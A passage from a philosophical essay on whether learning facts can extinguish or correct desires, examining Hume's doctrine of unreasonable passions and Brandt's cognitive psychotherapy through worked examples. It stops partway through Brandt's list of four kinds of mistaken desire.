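# Full-information tests of desire and whether facts alone can extinguish desires

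## Desires, ends and the ways a fact can bear on them

On a full-information test, a desire is rational, or shows what is good for the person who has it, only if it would survive her learning the relevant facts. Many philosophers come to such tests through the desire-fulfilment theory of well-being, which holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, notes that some writers regard it as the dominant account of the last century. He also describes an obvious problem with the theory, which is that people want things out of ignorance and getting them can do harm. The standard repair is to count only what a person would want if she knew the facts and appreciated them vividly, and Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy is a well-known procedure for determining this. The repair assumes that taking in the facts improves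 her desires. *Goodness and Rational Desire* (2008), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, lists as a problem for Brandt the question of whether exposure to truths actually corrects desire.

Ruth, for example, is seventeen and wants to be a vet for two reasons. She wants to stay in her home village, and the practice there will need somebody when the present vet retires. She also just wants to spend her days treating animals, and has nothing to add when someone asks what that is for.

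Wanting to be a vet in order to stay in the village is an instrumental desire, a desire for something as a means to something else. Wanting to treat animals, for no reason beyond that, is an intrinsic desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) points out that a person can want one thing in both ways at once, as a father wants his child to do well partly for the child's sake and partly because he would otherwise lose sleep. (It also has a name, "realizer desire", for wanting something that would be an instance of what one wants and not a means to it. Ruth's wish to be a vet is partly like that, since being a vet is one way of spending one's days treating animals.)

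Instrumental and intrinsic desires arise differently, and this affects how facts can change them. Ruth wants to stay, believes that being a vet would let her stay, and so comes to want to be a vet. Without that belief, the instrumental desire has no support, at least in a rational person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as fairly uncontroversial. The origin of intrinsic desires is less settled. Some may be innate. On one proposal, others form by association: a small child wants a dry bottom and a full stomach, its mother is repeatedly there when it gets them, and in time the child wants her presence for its own sake. If this is right, the child did not infer its way to the new desire, so there is no faulty premise for a later fact to expose.

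A desire's history also does not settle whether it is basic. Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, imagines a woman who has so long associated turning on taps with cool drinks that she now wants to turn on taps as an end in itself. He calls her desire basic because no other desire motivates it now. A thirsty person who learns that the water is off has no more use for the tap, but the same fact has no bearing on this woman's desire.

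### What a fact can do to a desire

Suppose Ruth wants to become a vet so that she can stay in her village, and then learns that the village practice will close when the old vet retires. She now knows that becoming a vet is not a means to staying, so she loses that reason for wanting the career. Her desire to stay is as strong as before, and she may look into teaching instead.

Suppose instead that the practice is safe, but Ruth sees that the vet's diary is full of vaccinations, arguments about bills and animals to put down. She had wanted a life of healing animals for its own sake, and this isn't that life. Her mistake was about the object of her desire, not a means to it. *Theorizing About Desire* (2008), a blog post, gives a smaller example, in which a person mistakes a plastic apple for a real one and feels tempted to eat it. According to the post, he intuitively does desire to eat the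 thing in front of him. But if a theory of desire is meant to identify which fulfilments are good for him, it should imply that he doesn't.

*Desires Based on False Beliefs* (2010), another blog post, distinguishes a belief that is part of what a person wants from a belief that the desire merely presupposes. Ordinary revenge involves the second kind. The avenger wants Joe to suffer given that Joe injured him, and wouldn't want this on the assumption that Joe did nothing. If Joe is innocent, the desire lapses, and nothing that happens to Joe can fulfil or frustrate it.

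A fact about the object can also leave a desire intact but make it unwise to act on. In Heathwood's example, someone badly wants a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. He wants the pie for its own sake, so again the fact doesn't show that the object is a poor means to something else he wants. If he learned of the allergy, he would probably stop wanting the pie, but he might still want it and turn it down because he also wants to avoid illness and go hiking. The fact would then have brought his other desires into conflict with his desire for the pie without extinguishing it, that is, without weakening it or making it disappear.

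In another version of the case, the practice stays open and the job is just as Ruth imagined it. She reads a four-hundred-page history of veterinary licensing, all of it true, and by the last chapter she no longer wants to be a vet, though nothing in the book bore on staying in the village or treating animals. Hubin gives less far-fetched examples. A diner wants tripe but would stop wanting it if he thought vividly about where it comes from. Someone wants to spend her life with a man but couldn't go on wanting this if she knew every thought he had ever had. Hubin attributes such losses to squeamishness or insecurity, and thinks they don't make it less rational to act on the desire while one has it.

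Learning that the practice will close, and learning what the vet does all day, both look like corrections. In each case Ruth had made a mistake by her own lights, about something she already cared about, and the fact exposes it. It also matters that it *is* a fact. Had a malicious cousin lied to her about the closure, Ruth would have dropped the career just the same, but she would have been worse placed for doing so, and the truth would give her reason to take it up again. The licensing history is another matter. A history full of errors would have bored her just as thoroughly, and a pill that flattened her enthusiasm would have had the same result with no information in it at all. Nobody would say that the pill had put her right about veterinary work. (If her boredom were evidence that the work itself would bore her, she would have learned something about the object after all, and losing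 the desire would look like a correction again.)

*Desires Based on False Beliefs* makes the same point more starkly. It describes a man whose brain implant would rewire him to crave grass if he had a lesson in botany. His present diet depends on his ignorance of botany, in the sense that learning some would change it. It hardly follows that he should be eating grass now.

The post then extends the verdict to a much stranger avenger, who wants Joe to suffer even if Joe is innocent, but who would lose this desire on learning that Joe never harmed him. His desire is belief-dependent, meaning that it would go if a particular belief went. *Desires Based on False Beliefs* classes the dependence as merely causal, like the implant, and so as no criticism of the desire. This seems too quick. The avenger would presumably have given the injury as his ground for hating Joe, and a false ground is not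 obviously the same sort of thing as a switch in the brain. One could reply that if he really does want an innocent man to suffer, the injury can't be his ground any longer. Whether losing the desire would be a correction depends on whether the supposed injury is still his ground for it or his belief in the injury merely causes it.

Ordinary cases can be hard to classify too. McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, describes someone who wants a coffee, recalls that it would be her third before noon, infers that it would make her nauseated, and finds that the desire is gone. Perhaps she lost it because she doesn't want to feel sick, which would be a correction. Or perhaps the thought of nausea made her queasy, in which case a vivid account of somebody else's nausea might have had the same effect. An observer who knew only that she no longer wanted the coffee couldn't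 tell which had happened.

### Whether a desire would go and whether it should

Two questions about desires and facts are easy to confuse. The psychological question is whether a person would lose a desire if they knew the facts. The normative question is whether they ought to give it up, or are irrational to keep it.

Hubin distinguishes whether a desire would survive knowledge of the facts from whether it should, starting with a case where the two answers agree. An investor who cares only about making money in the stock market wants to buy shares in Megamotors, which is about to crash. She ought not to buy the shares, and she would stop wanting them if she learned about the crash. Hubin argues that she ought not to buy them because she wants to make money and these shares won't make her any, not because her desire wouldn't survive the facts. He concludes that what matters is whether a desire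 should survive a vivid awareness of the facts, rather than whether it would.

Hubin then supposes that taking in all the facts might put the brain into an electrochemical state that wiped out the capacity to desire. No desire would survive, but this wouldn't show whether any of them was irrational. Facts can also fail to produce a desire to do something a person has reason to do. A woman might want a certain result and know that some act would bring it about with no downside for her, yet have a neurological quirk that stops any amount of reflection from making her want to do the act. She would still have a reason to do it. Hubin argues all this in defence of a Neo-Humean view, on which reasons for action come from the desires a person actually has, and anyone who rejects it will disagree with some of his conclusions. But the electrochemical example doesn't depend on that view, since almost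 anyone should agree that losing the capacity to desire in this way doesn't show which desires were worth having.

The normative question has two parts, whether a person ought to give up a desire and whether it is irrational to keep it. Parfit (2001) shows why these differ. He holds that facts provide reasons, while the rationality of a desire depends on the person's beliefs. If someone falsely believes that their hotel is on fire, it may be rational for them to jump into a canal, though they have no reason to jump. Likewise, before Ruth learns of the closure, it is quite rational for her to want the career as a way of staying at home, but the closure means that she has no reason of that sort to pursue it. Parfit adds that the two answers coincide when people know the relevant facts, which must be much of the appeal of testing desires against full information.

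Brandt's procedure doesn't close the gap between the psychological question and the normative one. Loeb (1995) quotes a rough description of the procedure as "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic". Facts and logic may well remove a desire, but calling the removal a correction is a further claim.

### Evaluative facts and arbitrary goals

It also matters which facts are on the list. That the practice is closing and that a dog with a broken leg is in pain are non-evaluative facts. Philosophers dispute whether there are any evaluative facts, but if there are, examples would be that veterinary work is worthwhile or that there is reason to relieve the dog's pain. Heathwood states the informed-desire theory in terms of non-evaluative facts only, and a theory of this kind can hardly do otherwise, because it is a form of subjectivism, the view that a person's attitudes make things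 good for her and do not merely indicate what is good. If the list included "this isn't worth having", it would contain a verdict about her good that didn't come from her attitudes, and consulting her desires would be a formality.

A final goal is the object of an intrinsic desire that guides an agent's plans. Treating animals is one of Ruth's. She may also intrinsically want the village football team to win, but that isn't a final goal if she never does anything about it. A final goal is arbitrary if the agent has no further reason for it and others would find it pointless. The stock example, which Heathwood takes from John Rawls, is a talented man whose aim in life is to count the blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. In another example, which Hubin adapts from Elizabeth Anscombe, a woman called Scarlet wants a saucer of mud. If she wants it to ward off poltergeists,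 she is mistaken about poltergeists. If she wants it because it comes from her old home and reminds her of it, other people can see the point. Her goal is arbitrary only if she has no further reason for wanting the mud.

On Hubin's view, nobody has a further reason for a basic desire. Physiology can explain why people want to avoid pain, but it doesn't justify that desire, and he thinks Scarlet's desire for mud differs from it only in being rare and hard to sympathise with. Many philosophers think instead that people can desire only what strikes them as good in some respect. McCormack illustrates this with Warren Quinn's Radioman, who turns on every radio he sees although he gets no satisfaction from it and sees nothing worthwhile in it. Radioman has a disposition, but on this view he has no desire that would make sense of what he does. On this view, too, Scarlet wants the mud only if it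 strikes her as good in some way, and perhaps she could be wrong about that.

Could information alone remove an arbitrary final goal, or only desires that rest on false beliefs? It can remove at least some desires that don't rest on error. The diner need not have had any false belief about tripe, and the facts would still put him off it. So the view that facts remove only desires resting on error is false as a psychological claim, though it fits naturally with Hume's doctrine that only false suppositions make a passion unreasonable. It also fits with instrumentalism, which Fehige's *Instrumentalism* defines as the doctrine that our choice of means can be more or less rational but our ends can't. Defenders of the view have to retreat to the normative claim that facts *correct* only such desires.

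The opposite simple answer is that enough facts would remove any pointless desire, which would make every pointless desire an ill-informed one. Heathwood, in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, lists the two as separate complaints against desire theories of welfare. The answer would suit theorists who count only informed desires, because they could then say that no fully informed person would spend his life counting grass. Heathwood finds it hard to see why full and vivid information must always have that effect. He reports a suspicion that those who expect it are unconsciously building in the removal of desires for things that it simply isn't good to get. If the information excludes evaluative facts, the grass-counter can learn how many years the lawns will take him, which friends will drift away and what else he might have done with his talents, and none of this need contradict anything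 he believed.

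## Hume's doctrine that only false suppositions make a passion unreasonable

On David Hume's view, if nothing the grass-counter learns contradicts anything he believed, his aim contains no mistake that reasoning could correct. Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, argued for this in Book 2 of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), in a section on what moves the will (Treatise 2.3.3). He uses "passion" to cover desire and aversion as well as hope, fear, grief and joy, and he thinks some passions are so calm that people mistake them for reason.

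Hume rejects the old idea that reason and passion compete for control of a person and that reason ought to win. He first argues that reason only compares ideas, as in arithmetic, or discovers causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts with somebody to find out what sum will settle the debt, and he would have no use for the arithmetic if he didn't care about the debt. Likewise, learning that one thing causes another doesn't motivate a person who is indifferent to both. So reason only directs an impulse that comes from somewhere else. Because it has no impulse of its own, it can't resist a passion either, which is why Hume calls it the "slave of the passions".

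He then offers a second argument as confirmation, and this is the one that bears on full-information tests:

1. A passion is an "original existence". It isn't a copy of anything, so it represents nothing.
2. To be contrary to truth or reason is to be an idea that disagrees with the thing it is supposed to copy.
3. So no passion, taken by itself, is contrary to truth or reason.
4. Judgements do represent things. So a passion can be contrary to reason only in so far as a false judgement accompanies it.

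Hume writes that his anger does not refer to any other object, just as his being thirsty or more than five feet tall does not. Anger therefore cannot be false, any more than a person's height can.

Hume allows people to call a passion unreasonable in two cases. In the first, the passion rests on the false supposition that something exists, as when a child dreads a ghost in the attic. In the second, a person acting on a passion misjudges causes and effects, and so chooses means that won't achieve the end. Ruth makes this mistake if she trains as a vet so that she can stay in a village whose veterinary practice is about to close.

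Hume's own example doesn't quite fit either description. He writes that he may want a fruit because he thinks it tastes excellent, but that his longing stops once somebody convinces him he is wrong. The fruit exists, and his mistake is about its taste. When he restated the argument in 1740, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, he described the first kind of error more broadly, as expecting pleasure or pain from an object that won't produce it. In his example there, he makes one error by thinking a disagreeable fruit is delicious when he sees it from a distance, and a second by choosing the wrong way to get it. He denies that there is any third kind of error. The broader version is better to work with, since most disappointments are over things that exist but differ from what people expected.

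Even in these cases, Hume thinks that, strictly speaking, the judgement is unreasonable, not the passion. Calling the passion unreasonable is, as he put it in 1740, "a figurative and improper way of speaking".

When a passion rests on no false supposition and the means are adequate, Hume holds that the understanding "can neither justify nor condemn" it. In his best-known example, it isn't contrary to reason for him to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger. He adds that it wouldn't be contrary to reason to choose his own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness, or to prefer what he acknowledges to be his lesser good to his greater. Since he acknowledges that the good is lesser, this last preference can't be explained as a miscalculation. Hume isn't recommending these preferences, which the understanding can't justify either. He can still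 call someone who prefers the world's destruction to a scratched finger wicked, because he thinks that actions can deserve praise or blame without being reasonable or unreasonable.

Piper (1988), in *Hume on Rational Final Ends*, reports that commentators often attribute the passage to Hume's love of attention-getting exaggeration, and that others have looked elsewhere in the *Treatise* for an account of which ends are rational. She argues that the other passages don't supply one and that Hume meant exactly what he wrote. The rest of this section reads the passage literally.

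### Whether passions yield at once

In the next paragraph of the Treatise, Hume adds that as soon as we see that a supposition is false, or that some means won't work, "our passions yield to our reason without any opposition". This is a psychological claim, and it doesn't follow from the argument that passions represent nothing, though Hume presents it as an obvious consequence. That argument concerns what would make a passion count as unreasonable. We would have to observe people to find out whether someone's longing for a fruit stops when he hears that it is sour, or lingers.

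Hume needs the claim that a passion ends when we discover that the judgement behind it is false, because he concludes from it that reason and passion can never compete for control of the will. If a person could reject the judgement and still feel the passion, that would look very much like the combat he was trying to explain away.

The claim is most plausible for instrumental desires. Hume calls the willing of a means "secondary" because it depends on the supposition that the means will work, and he becomes indifferent to the means when he discovers that it won't. Fears are harder for him to explain, and his own book contains a well-known counterexample. At Treatise 1.3.13, he describes a man hanging from a high tower in an iron cage who trembles when he looks down, even though he knows from experience that the iron is solid and that he is perfectly safe.

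Hume explains the trembling by custom, his word for the habits of thought that repeated experience leaves behind. The man has learned to connect height with falling, and falling with injury and death, from cases in which nothing was holding anybody up. Such habits carry over to sufficiently similar situations. The depth below him strikes him so strongly that the thought of the iron holding him up can't cancel its effect. His imagination produces fear, and the fear makes the idea of falling livelier, which produces more fear.

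The man knows that the bars will hold, but he is still afraid. Philosophers now call such an emotion recalcitrant. The case is also awkward for Hume's doctrine. Under the doctrine, a passion is unreasonable only if a false judgement accompanies it, so the man's fear was open to criticism while he thought the bars might give way, but not once he had checked them and judged correctly that they would hold. Most people would say the opposite, that his trembling makes less sense after he has checked.

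Hume has a possible reply, which he partly develops. He thinks a belief is just a lively idea related to a present impression, and that custom makes the man's idea of falling livelier than a mere fiction. The man therefore has something close to a second belief, which conflicts with his belief that he is safe. Hume assigns the belief in safety to the judgement and the idea of falling to the imagination, so the conflict is between judgement and imagination and doesn't involve passion. On this account, the fear still rests on a false supposition, which continues to affect the man even though he has rejected it.

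This saves the claim that passions yield, but it means that someone can know a fact, say so, and bet his life on it without having perceived it in the sense that makes passions yield. If the only evidence that he has perceived it is that the passion has gone, the claim becomes true by definition and does not predict what would happen to a desire in someone who learned the facts.

In Book 2, Hume returns to heights and observes that people tremble at the edge of a precipice even though they know that they are safe and can choose whether to take another step. The thought of safety immediately checks the thought of falling, and the clash between the two produces the same sort of fear as real uncertainty would.

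Passions also take time to change. Hume calls them "slow and restive" and the imagination quick. He compares the mind to a stringed instrument, which keeps sounding for a while after each stroke, unlike a wind instrument, which falls silent as soon as the breath stops. He kept the comparison in his later *Dissertation on the Passions*, and the modernised text at Early Modern Texts glosses "restive" as "hard to budge". This is a smaller difficulty than the cage. One could read "the moment we perceive the falshood" loosely and let the longing for the fruit fade over an afternoon. But anyone testing a desire against the facts would then have to wait for the result, and Hume doesn't say how long.

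The cage and the precipice are both examples of fear, but Hume's remarks on custom suggest that desires can also persist when beliefs are corrected. Hume writes that a man who has become a drunkard on red wine will go after white with almost the same violence. The habit spreads to white wine without a mistaken belief, so correcting the man's beliefs about wine probably wouldn't stop him. Beliefs don't settle the strength of a passion either. According to Hume, people may acknowledge that something is valuable or odious but feel very little about it until an orator describes it vividly.

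### What "founded on" means

Hume never explains what it means for a passion to be "founded on" a false supposition. He might mean that the false belief started the passion, or that it sustains the passion now.

Suppose that Ruth became interested in animals at eight, when an aunt told her that her grandfather, whom she had never met, had been a vet. Ruth wanted to be like him and started helping at the village practice on Saturdays. At sixteen she finds out that her grandfather sold insurance and that the aunt had mixed him up with his brother. She still goes to the practice on Saturdays, and she still wants to spend her days treating animals.

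If "founded on" means "started by", Ruth's desire will always be founded on a falsehood, because nothing she learns can change how it began. Hume's prediction also fails, since she has seen the error and still has the desire. If it means "sustained by", the desire was founded on the belief when she was eight but no longer is. Had the aunt corrected herself within the week, Ruth would probably have gone back to wanting to drive a train. By sixteen, she would have wanted to treat animals whatever her grandfather had done for a living. On this second reading, Hume's prediction doesn't apply to her, and neither does the criticism that her desire is unreasonable.

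The second reading fits the Treatise better, because Hume requires that a false judgement *accompany* an unreasonable passion, and none accompanies Ruth's passion at sixteen. It is also more sensible. Under a standard that made every desire with a mistake in its history unreasonable, the desires behind many marriages would be unreasonable too.

Hume also explains how a desire can persist without the belief that started it. He thinks repetition first makes an activity easier and then produces an inclination towards it, and that it can give people a relish for what they found harsh at first. People who pursue something because they enjoy the pursuit also come to care about the thing pursued. A very rich man out hunting doesn't need a partridge, but he is still annoyed when he misses one. Eight years of Saturdays might have affected Ruth in both ways. Chamberlain, in *Hume's "General Rules"*,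 quotes Hume on people's similar tendency to carry maxims "beyond those reasons, which first induc'd us to establish them".

It may be hard to tell at first whether a desire no longer depends on the belief that produced it or is just fading slowly. If Ruth learned about the insurance on Friday and still wants to go to the practice on Saturday, her desire could still be fading. If she still wants to go a year later, that explanation is no longer very believable.

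Hume's discussion of scholars complicates the idea of a sustaining belief. He describes philosophers who wreck their health and neglect their fortunes in search of truths that they consider useful to the world, though their whole conduct shows that they care nothing for mankind. If they came to believe that their discoveries didn't matter, they would lose all enjoyment of their studies. Hume admits that this "seems to be a contradiction", and it is hard to reconcile with his earlier argument that nobody cares about the causes of things to which he is indifferent. His answer is that the pleasure of study comes mainly from exercising the mind, but that people can't keep their attention on a question they regard as trivial. The thought of usefulness, helped by a faint imaginary sympathy with those who might benefit, keeps their attention on the question. Similarly, Hume says, a rich hunter gets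 no satisfaction from shooting crows, because nobody eats them.

Suppose that one of these scholars is mistaken, and his theorems about conic sections are of no use to anyone. A false belief sustains his desire to work on them, and learning the truth would extinguish it. Read literally, Hume's doctrine seems to make this desire unreasonable. Yet the scholar's mistake concerns the welfare of people he doesn't care about, and if he discovered it, he would mostly lose his concentration. This seems closer to Ruth losing her ambition because a dull book bores her than to Ruth learning that the practice is closing. Hume's phrase "founded on" doesn't distinguish a belief that is the person's ground for a desire from one that merely keeps the desire going.

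### Whether passions represent, and whether falsehood is the right standard

The premise that passions represent nothing is the weakest part of the argument. Hume compares being angry to being more than five feet tall, which has no object, even though he had written a few pages earlier that the constant object of hatred or anger is a creature with thought and consciousness.

Piper develops the objection in *Hume's Metaethics*. A person can't tell from a knotted stomach, a racing heart and tightness in the temples whether she is feeling grief, fear or aversion. She also needs to know what the feeling is about, such as the death of a close friend, a threat of violence or a calf's carcass in the butcher's window. Piper adds that this object is normally also part of the passion's cause. She concludes that either passions themselves represent things or some supposition about an object always accompanies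 them. Either way, a person can be mistaken about the object, so passions can be contrary to reason after all.

One reply is that the idea of an object can bring about a passion without being part of it. Grüne-Yanoff and McClennen read Hume this way in *Hume's Framework for a Natural History of the Passions*. On their reading, a passion can originate by way of an idea without being reducible to that idea. The friend's death would then explain the grief without being something that the grief represents. This is faithful to Hume but not very satisfying, since people grieve over a death and not merely because of it.

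A better reply gives up the premise and keeps most of the conclusion. An order for soup is about soup, but it can't be false. If desires are similar, they can have objects and still not conflict with the truth, which is what Hume needs. The reply works less well for fear, because being afraid of a dog seems to involve taking the dog to be dangerous, and the dog may be harmless. But even then, Hume already accepts the second of Piper's alternatives. He agrees that a passion may be called unreasonable when a false judgement accompanies it, and would dispute only whether the fault belongs to the passion or to the judgement.

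In any case, the objection doesn't apply to Hume's man who prefers the destruction of the world to the scratching of his finger. Piper is surely right that his preference involves ideas of both events, but those ideas may be accurate. To find an error in the preference, one would have to hold that it falsely represents the destruction as better than the scratch. That claim appeals to evaluative facts and requires a further argument that desires represent their objects as good.

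A different objection draws on Parfit's hotel guest, who wants to jump into the canal because he falsely believes the hotel is on fire. His desire is unreasonable by Hume's criterion. But if the alarm is ringing and there is smoke in the corridor, his belief is sensible and his desire is rational. The criterion can also be too lenient. Suppose a woman longs for a fruit because her horoscope promised it would be delicious, and by luck it is. Her longing involves no false judgement, so it passes Hume's test, although her reason for expecting to enjoy the fruit is silly.

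Hume could reply that he isn't assessing how well people handle their evidence. He defines reason as the discovery of truth or falsehood, so "contrary to reason" means little more than "at odds with the truth". In 1740 he insists that mistakes of fact are usually innocent, and that a person who makes one is "more to be lamented than blam'd". Hume is discussing moral guilt there, and a person can be irrational without being guilty, so the passage doesn't fully answer the objection. But it suggests that "mistaken" is the fairest translation of his "unreasonable". He and Parfit can then agree about the hotel guest, but this means admitting that the doctrine isn't a theory of irrational desire.

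One could instead amend the doctrine to say that a desire is unreasonable when it rests on a *badly supported* belief. That would deal with both the guest and the horoscope, but it would make the doctrine less useful for full-information tests. Giving people the facts shows which of their beliefs are false, but not necessarily which were badly supported. The woman with the horoscope, for example, would learn that the fruit is delicious and go on wanting it.

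### Final goals that rest on no belief

The finger example might suggest that hardly any goals are open to correction. On Hume's psychology this isn't so. He thinks that desires mostly arise from the prospect of pleasure or pain, and a prospect can be false. If the grass-counter took up counting because he expected to enjoy it, and he doesn't enjoy it, he has made the same mistake as the man with the fruit. (Whether he then wanted the counting for its own sake, or only for the pleasure, is a fair question.)

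But Hume also recognises passions that arise without any such prospect, from "a natural impulse or instinct, which is perfectly unaccountable". His examples include hunger, lust, the desire that one's enemies suffer and the desire that one's friends be happy. In these cases the pleasure of getting the thing comes from wanting it and doesn't explain the wanting. If counting grass is like this for the grass-counter, his desire needs no belief to support it. He may still count badly, or think there is a lawn where there isn't one. Once he has corrected errors of that kind, his goal doesn't depend on any false belief. The same is true of wanting one's friends to be happy, so the fact that a goal can't be corrected in this way doesn't count against it.

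The facts might still extinguish the goal. Hume allows that reason can excite a new passion by informing a person that a proper object of that passion exists, and the new passion may oppose the old one. As Grüne-Yanoff and McClennen reconstruct his view, two passions cancel each other only if they arise from the same object, pull in contrary directions and are equally strong. Otherwise the stronger may decide what the person does while the weaker remains. So the grass-counter might learn that his friends are drifting away, care a great deal, and spend his Sundays with them while still wanting to count grass.

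## Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Hume could allow that the grass-counter's love of his friends outweighs his wish to count grass without changing that wish. But the American moral philosopher Richard Brandt argued in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) that a person who goes over the relevant facts often and vividly enough may weaken or lose an intrinsic desire, even one she never inferred from any belief. He called this process cognitive psychotherapy, and he proposed to call a desire irrational if it wouldn't survive it.

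Brandt had much in common with Hume. According to Sennett's *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Brandt held that beliefs never motivate people without desires, and that we can criticise a desire only by showing what would happen to it if evidence and logic influenced it as much as possible. To show that evidence and logic can influence an intrinsic desire at all, he needed psychology as well as philosophy, and he spent almost a hundred pages on it.

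### The parts of the procedure

In Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy, a person repeatedly brings relevant, available information to mind, in an ideally vivid way and at an appropriate time. Brandt noticed that many treatments include a step in which patients face the facts about something they want or dread, and he adopted only that step. The name is misleading, because his procedure isn't a treatment and doesn't belong to the similarly named school of therapy.

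In the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, "available" information is whatever a person could in theory learn through the science of her own time. Murphy (1999) contrasts Brandt's test, which requires only established facts, with similar tests from Henry Sidgwick and Peter Railton, which require perfect or full information. A woman who wanted to smoke in 1900 couldn't have found out that smoking causes lung cancer, so under Brandt's test that fact had no bearing on whether her desire was rational. One question in the lecture notes is why all true facts shouldn't count. Brandt's restriction is easy to defend as an account of rationality, since it would be odd to call the woman irrational for not knowing what nobody knew. It is harder to defend when Brandt also wants his test to replace the word "good", because cigarettes were as bad for her lungs in 1900 as they would be now.

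For Brandt, a fact is relevant to a desire if bringing it to mind would make a difference to the desire or, as Velleman (1988) puts it, would have a specific effect on it. One of the main objections to the test concerns this account of relevance.

A representation is ideally vivid if the person is alert, pictures the fact in detail and has no doubt that it is true. She may have to represent the fact this way many times. As for the appropriate time, Brandt's psychology suggests that she should think of the fact together with the thing she wants. A smoker who thinks about her lungs on one day and cigarettes on another hasn't done this. Velleman and Allan Gibbard have both questioned whether vividness can play the role Brandt gives it.

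In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of her *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper quotes Brandt's admission that people can't hold every feature of their options in mind at once. Brandt advises them to picture the outcomes and their probabilities as vividly and evenly as possible, and to accept that this falls short of the ideal.

Brandt also requires the person to rely on reflection alone. Nobody may influence her through prestige, use evaluative language, or reward or punish her, and she may not use artificially induced feelings such as relaxation. These restrictions are there because such influences could bring in somebody's values along with the facts. If a teacher whom Ruth worships tells her that vets' hours are long and that medicine is a nobler calling, and she loses interest in animals, the hours may have had nothing to do with it. Piper points out that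 the procedure still isn't free of values, since it favours self-scrutiny and analysis over spontaneity and intuition. She doesn't count this against Brandt, because she thinks any rational discussion requires the same preference.

The ban on relaxation is harder to understand, since relaxing doesn't commit anyone to a set of values. The ban also weakens Brandt's evidence. Sennett observes that many of the therapies that confront patients with facts also use relaxation or hypnosis, on the theory that a relaxed patient takes in more. If the theory is right, the success of these therapies doesn't show that the facts would have worked without the relaxation. Sennett adds that repetition and good timing aren't information either, and he can't find a principled reason for keeping them while banning the others. Perhaps Brandt could say that repetition and timing only help the person attend to the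 facts, but relaxation apparently does that too.

### Rational desires and the word "good"

Brandt's definitions are meant for intrinsic desires and aversions. "Rational Desires", published about ten years before the book, defines a desire as intrinsic if it would persist when the person put out of mind the probable consequences of getting the thing, and anything else that isn't part of the idea of it. A desire is irrational, in a given person, if it wouldn't survive a vivid awareness of knowable propositions. Brandt calls all other desires rational, but he doesn't mean that it would be irrational to lack them.

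In the book's slightly different wording, a desire is rational for a person if careful cognitive psychotherapy would leave it in place *or produce it*. So a desire that Ruth doesn't yet have can be rational for her. The same desire can be irrational for her sister, if the facts would affect them differently.

Brandt also assesses the rationality of actions. As Hubin explains, an action is rational "to a first approximation" if the person, with her actual desires, would have done it had her beliefs and her awareness of the facts been as good as possible. It is *fully* rational if she would have done it in that condition and with only rational desires. Finding the cheapest supplier of something she would stop wanting after cognitive psychotherapy is rational in the first sense but probably not in the second.

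Brandt then proposes that philosophers replace "good" with "rationally desired". This is a reform, so it doesn't matter much if ordinary speakers mean something else by "good". He claims that any identifiable point people make with "good", at least in the uses philosophers care about, can be made in terms of rational desire without a value word. He also claims that talk of rational desire lets people say things that "good" is too inflexible to express. On this proposal, a person who asks whether fame is good could instead ask whether she would still want it after going over what famous people's lives are like, and psychologists could help her find out.

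Sennett is suspicious of the phrase "identifiable point". If Brandt counts a point as identifiable only when descriptive language can express it, his first claim is trivial. Otherwise, he has to deal with the view, which Sennett takes from R. M. Hare, that moral words prescribe as well as describe. According to Piper, Brandt thinks that people who call an action rational both describe and recommend it. That is plausible for "rational" in its ordinary sense, but it is less clear that "would survive cognitive psychotherapy" recommends anything, at least to somebody who hasn't yet seen why survival should matter.

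### How a thought could weaken a desire

Brandt took his account of how desires change from the learning theory of his day. In Piper's summary, it includes three ways of acquiring a desire or an aversion. In classical conditioning, a neutral experience accompanies something innately pleasant or unpleasant until the person responds to both in the same way. In what Brandt calls direct conditioning, the thought of something that used to be pleasant is repeatedly paired with something unpleasant, and the person starts to avoid it. In stimulus generalisation, a person who has learned to like one thing comes to like similar things too, and the more similar they are, the more the person likes them.

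A person can lose a desire in corresponding ways. In inhibition, the pleasant thing stops accompanying the neutral one, and the attraction gradually fades. Counter-conditioning replaces the pleasant thing with something unpleasant. In discrimination, the person reminds herself how the thing she likes differs from the things it resembles. Piper regards discrimination as the most important of the three for Brandt's argument and illustrates it with an adult who has an overwhelming craving for condensed milk. As an infant he was comforted and fed condensed milk at the same time, and he now turns to it when he might turn to his friends. He needs to learn that the milk and the comfort are different things and can occur separately.

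Brandt goes beyond Hume because, on Brandt's theory, a fact can weaken even a desire that doesn't rest on an inference, such as the craving for condensed milk. The fact would weaken the craving by weakening the association behind it.

The theory needs one further assumption, which is that thoughts can stand in for events. A rat stops pressing a lever when food no longer arrives, but the man with the condensed milk is only supposed to think about the difference between milk and affection. Brandt calls this a kind of verbal self-stimulation. Piper complains that he doesn't develop the idea far enough to show how words would connect with emotion, desire and memory. The complaint is fair, because if picturing a fact doesn't work on a desire in roughly the way that experience does, studies of conditioning tell us little about what reflection could achieve. (Later experiments bear on this, and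 some of them make extinction look less like unlearning than Brandt supposed.)

### Four kinds of mistaken desire

Brandt picks out four kinds of desire that he expects to do badly under cognitive psychotherapy.

The most familiar cases are desires that depend on false beliefs. In Piper's example, someone wants to be a stockbroker because she thinks her parents want lifelong financial security for her, then finds out that they care more about her happiness. The example isn't ideal, since her desire looks instrumental and Hume could have dealt with it. Brandt's theory has more to add when the desire is intrinsic and the false belief only helped to start it. Ruth's interest in animals, for example, began when her aunt wrongly told her that her grandfather was a vet. Hume's phrase "founded on" left it unclear whether such a desire is open to criticism, but Brandt can give a definite answer.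 Ruth's desire is irrational if and only if she would lose interest in animals after repeatedly and vividly reminding herself that her grandfather sold insurance.

The second kind consists of desires and aversions that people pick up from their culture, including its advertising, rather than from experience of the thing itself. Piper mentions someone who dislikes a low-prestige occupation that might be satisfying in practice. If the occupation is plumbing, he could find out what plumbers do all week and how they feel about it. But culture also gives people many desires that experience would confirm. A child brought up to think swimming is fun will usually turn out to be right, so a desire's cultural origin is at most a reason to suspect it.

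Third, people generalise from untypical cases. Someone once bitten by a dog may assume that all dogs are likely to bite and come to dislike them all.

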